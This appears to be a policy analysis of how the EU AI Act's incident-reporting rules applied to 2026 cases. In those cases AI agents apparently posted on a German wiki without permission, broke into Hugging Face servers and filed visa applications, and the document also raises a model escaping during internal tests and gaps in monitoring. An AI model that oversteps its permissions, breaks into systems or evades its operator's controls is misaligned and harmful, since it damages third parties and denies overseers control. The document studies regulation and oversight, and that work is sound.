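On 7 September, reporters in Brussels asked Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesman, about the case. "We have indeed received an incident report," he replied, as quoted by the news agency AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site'* (2026). ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), from the Spanish agency EFE, also reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the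 hijacked German wiki* and *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, by the consultant Hennis (2026), both took the report to be about the wiki.

Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Its source was its own earlier article about a Commission warning that incident reporting is not just a "tick-box". Regnier had used the same expression on 7 September, so both versions probably come from the same briefing.

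Regnier's quoted remarks don't resolve the conflict because he doesn't name the incident in them. He may have meant OpenAI's earlier report to the AI Office about Hugging Face. He seems more likely to have meant the wiki, since reporters had asked about it and he added that the Commission was "looking into it". But he would not say when the report had arrived, and neither he nor OpenAI has said under which provision the company filed it.

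The filing date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay". If OpenAI filed a report in the three days between the researchers' publication and the briefing, it did so months after the agents' first posts and weeks after its leadership learned of them. If it had filed in July, it would have told the regulator without telling the public, which the Act allows.

### The legal dispute over Hugging Face

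OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but it may not have had to. Under Article 3(49), an event is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the Act's four kinds of harm. Fischer and Presta think the break-in arguably caused none of them. Nobody was hurt, no critical infrastructure failed, and they see no infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They cite an October 2026 article by Hannes Bastians and Herbosch to support this doubt, but that article concluded that the break-in was reportable, while warning that future incidents may not be.

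Serious harm to property is one of the two harms that leave room for argument. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems interprets the same definition and requires both damage above 5% of the property's price and a loss of function. If an agent breaks into servers that cost €10 million and the owner spends €800,000 on repairs, the damage is 8% of the price. But if technicians get the servers running again within a day, the owner can still use them as before, so the draft would probably not count this as serious harm to property.

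The other is a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If an agent copied the personal data of a platform's users, the platform or the AI developer might have broken data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But according to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data.

The Commission's own reading of the Act would cover Hugging Face more easily. Its non-binding guidelines of July 2025 for general-purpose AI providers "clarified", in Fischer and Presta's paraphrase, that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The Code's five-day deadline applies to the same kind of event, including "cyberattacks" in act legal's summary.

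Like the Code, the guidelines can't add a fifth harm to the Act's four. The Commission could argue that a serious breach normally damages property or infringes data protection duties. A court might accept this for some breaches, but it would be harder to persuade that every serious breach is reportable, even one that harmed nobody. A company that didn't report such a breach would have a reasonable defence based on the Act's text. Cautious companies still have a reason to report, because they now know from the guidelines what the Commission expects. The guidelines' self-binding effect would also make it hard for the Commission to excuse one company and fine another for the same omission.

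The wiki incident fits the definition less closely. The agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it, and no one has shown measurable harm. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code sets deadlines, but not for this kind of event. The incident may count as a near miss, which signatories don't have to report separately.

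### Whether testing before release is exempt

Even if a break-in counts as a serious incident, a company may have another defence, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. OpenAI said that an internal research model it never released was mostly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, The Next Web reports. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers argue the Act does not cover such testing because of this exemption.

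If they are right, a company could run its most capable model internally for months without having to report any harm the model caused. That would be odd for a law on systemic risk, but it follows fairly directly from the wording, which only lawmakers can change.

The strongest reply is that the exemption covers testing, and agents that have broken into another company's systems are no longer part of a test. Article 2(8) also excludes real-world testing from the exemption. This is of limited help to the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its models to reach Hugging Face.

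The Commission may avoid the problem by relying on a different duty in Article 55, to assess and reduce systemic risks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Suppose a company sells version 5 of a model and version 6 escapes during an internal test. Version 5 is on the market, so Article 55 applies to it. The Commission could ask whether version 5 has the same abilities and whether the company had assessed the risk of a similar escape. It could also argue that the two versions are one model at different stages of development. Either approach would require technical evidence from the company. The exemption therefore looks like a stronger defence against the reporting duty than against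 questions about how a company manages risk.

It is unclear whether OpenAI would use the exemption for the wiki incident or the RubyGems incident, because neither the company nor the Commission has publicly said what kind of model was involved.

### What moved OpenAI to report one event and not another

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but as of 18 September it had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. The simplest explanation is that the RubyGems incident was less severe. Hugging Face appears to be the worst of OpenAI's known incidents, and Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The following table compares four other possible explanations.

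| Possible cause | Hugging Face (reported) | Wiki (disputed) | RubyGems (not reported) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance that lists cybersecurity breaches | Applied | Probably did not apply | Unclear, since OpenAI could not confirm an attack |
| A victim likely to notice | Yes | Unlikely, as the site was dormant | Possibly |
| Publicity from outsiders | None needed, as OpenAI published the case | From 4 September | From 11 September |
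| The Commission's power to fine | Began within weeks of the incident | In force when the case became public | In force when the case became public |

OpenAI's choices fit the guidance fairly well, but a company that judged events only by their severity would have made the same ones. OpenAI reported the event that clearly belonged to a category in the Code and the guidelines, and did not report one that it didn't consider an attack. If it did report the wiki, guidance explains even less of its behavior, because neither the Act nor the Code clearly required that report. In June 2026 OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, so its staff were probably not following a procedure based on the Code.

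Whether the victim was likely to discover the breach may also have mattered. Hugging Face is an active technology company that could investigate a break-in and publish the results itself, whereas a dormant wiki has hardly anyone to notice an intruder. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, lists breached companies among those who brought recent incidents to light. If OpenAI expected Hugging Face to reveal the breach, it would have gained little by hiding it, but there is no direct evidence that this was its reason for disclosing it.

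Publicity has the clearest effect on what OpenAI told the public. The company said nothing about the wiki until researchers published their findings, which it confirmed within a day. On 16 September, twelve days after those findings and five days after the ones about RubyGems, it released a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by its models. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers which cases the company will disclose, how it will decide and what each report will contain. OpenAI also published six reports on unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), the company also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

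OpenAI had signed the Code about fourteen months earlier, and the Commission had been able to fine it for six weeks. The framework's timing therefore suggests that publicity was its immediate cause. The Code may have influenced the framework's content, and the new power to fine may have made the publicity more worrying. But publicity did not lead to a formal report on RubyGems in the week after the researchers published. Publicity seems to have influenced OpenAI's public statements more than its formal reports to the regulator.

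The Commission's power to fine can't fully explain the Hugging Face notification either. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, before that power began on 2 August, although it knew the date was close. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that senior Commission officials responded to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents on 31 July by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. The wiki and RubyGems cases became public after the power took effect, but OpenAI still did not report RubyGems.

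### The same break-in under California law

California is a useful comparison because the company and the break-in are the same but the law is different. The state's SB 53 is binding and sets fixed reporting deadlines. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

The deadlines made no difference because the Hugging Face event did not meet the law's narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met that definition. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both have shorter deadlines but essentially the same definition, so they probably would not have covered the event either.

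In the EU, by contrast, the definition was vaguer, officials had interpreted it broadly, and a report followed. The guidance may have contributed to this, because a cautious lawyer will usually advise reporting when the law is uncertain and the regulator has published a broad interpretation, but doesn't have that reason when officials say an event falls outside the law. However, the two regulators also differ in their powers and their relationships with OpenAI, and we can't tell from one incident which of these differences mattered.

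US federal agencies have since chosen broad, non-binding definitions. In October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that the practices cover cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and undermines its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. They also cover near misses.

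These practices would probably cover the visa applications, which most harm-based definitions exclude because the State Department processed none of them. The practices can't have prompted Anthropic to disclose the case, because the disclosure came first. The company may instead have been responding to political pressure. It and five other companies had signed a White House accord on controls and audits at the end of September.

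### From voluntary documents to planned investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents about their incidents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, as Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin recounts that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the Commission wanted to know whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

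The AI Office's judgement was about the documents and was not a finding that either company had broken its duty to report. OpenAI had published a technical report on Hugging Face and allowed an outside investigation, and Anthropic had published a detailed report on its own cases. These voluntary disclosures still lacked information the AI Office wanted, so it used its binding powers to request it. The Commission can fine a company for giving incomplete information in reply to a formal request, which makes an omission there riskier than one in a voluntary document.

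In November, the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report by the journalist Maximilian Henning, who was told by a spokesperson that the questions covered three points:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response.

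The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It evidently allowed for the possibility that there were incidents it didn't know about.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. Stanciuc said the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Investigations could lead to fines, but the Commission may first have to settle whether the research exemption applies.

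In an open letter to EU leaders, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and a group of researchers called on the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations. The 2026 incidents support the case for verification, because the AI Office can't judge whether a company has reported everything if the company is its only source.

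### Who found the incidents

Outside researchers revealed two of the six incidents in the first table, the wiki and RubyGems incidents. OpenAI may already have known about at least one of them. The Next Web writes that researchers found the wiki episode and that none of the monitoring in place caught it, but it also cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. The company may have detected the episode and said nothing, or someone outside may have told the company privately.

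The six cases are also a poor sample. Outsiders mostly find incidents that leave traces on public websites, while incidents inside a company or on a private network usually become known only if the company or the victim discloses them. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account that the misaligned behaviour reported at several leading developers involved tens of thousands of incidents. At that scale, a total depends heavily on what each company counts as an incident.

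The AI Office could estimate how many incidents a company misses by comparing the company's records with outsiders' findings. Suppose outside researchers find 10 incidents involving the company's agents, and the company had already recorded 4 of them. That suggests the company detects about 40% of incidents. If its records contain 60 incidents in all, the true total would be around 150 (60 ÷ 0.4).

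The estimate assumes that the company is as likely to detect an incident that outsiders find as any other. If incidents on public websites are easier for both the company and outsiders to spot, the company misses more than 60% of incidents. The AI Office would also need records from before the researchers published, which it now has the power to request.

Hennis points out that watching public forums, one of the monitoring methods in the Code's Measure 3.5, could have found the wiki posts. The method is optional, and nobody outside OpenAI and the AI Office knows whether OpenAI was using it.

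In September 2026, GovAI proposed seven ways to improve reporting rules in the EU and the US states. The right-hand column adds a related problem from the 2026 incidents.

| Proposal | Related problem in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Require reports of near misses | The wiki episode caused no proven harm |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI had not released the main model behind the Hugging Face breach |
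| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | The outside investigation of Hugging Face was voluntary and limited in scope |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Outsiders had to trace the wiki posts to OpenAI |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Researchers had to reconstruct deleted wiki pages |
| Test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly | Companies fear that others will use their reports against them |
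| Require repair plans, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute found few details on how members use the agreement.

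Most of GovAI's proposals would increase the number of detected events that companies report, or improve what regulators learn from them. Identifying whose agent acted would also help with detection, because a website owner could then trace strange activity to a developer and complain. Extending the reporting duty to near misses would produce many more reports. The European Banking Authority had to raise its threshold for payment incidents after receiving too many trivial reports, and a broad definition could cause the same problem with AI agents.

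Legal protection would remove some of companies' reasons to stay silent. A candid report shows what failed and when engineers knew, which Hoefer notes could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. But with protection, a careless company might also file a quick report mainly to avoid a penalty. GovAI proposes a pilot. If only some companies or kinds of incident were eligible at first, regulators could compare reporting with and without the protection, which nobody can do with the 2026 cases.
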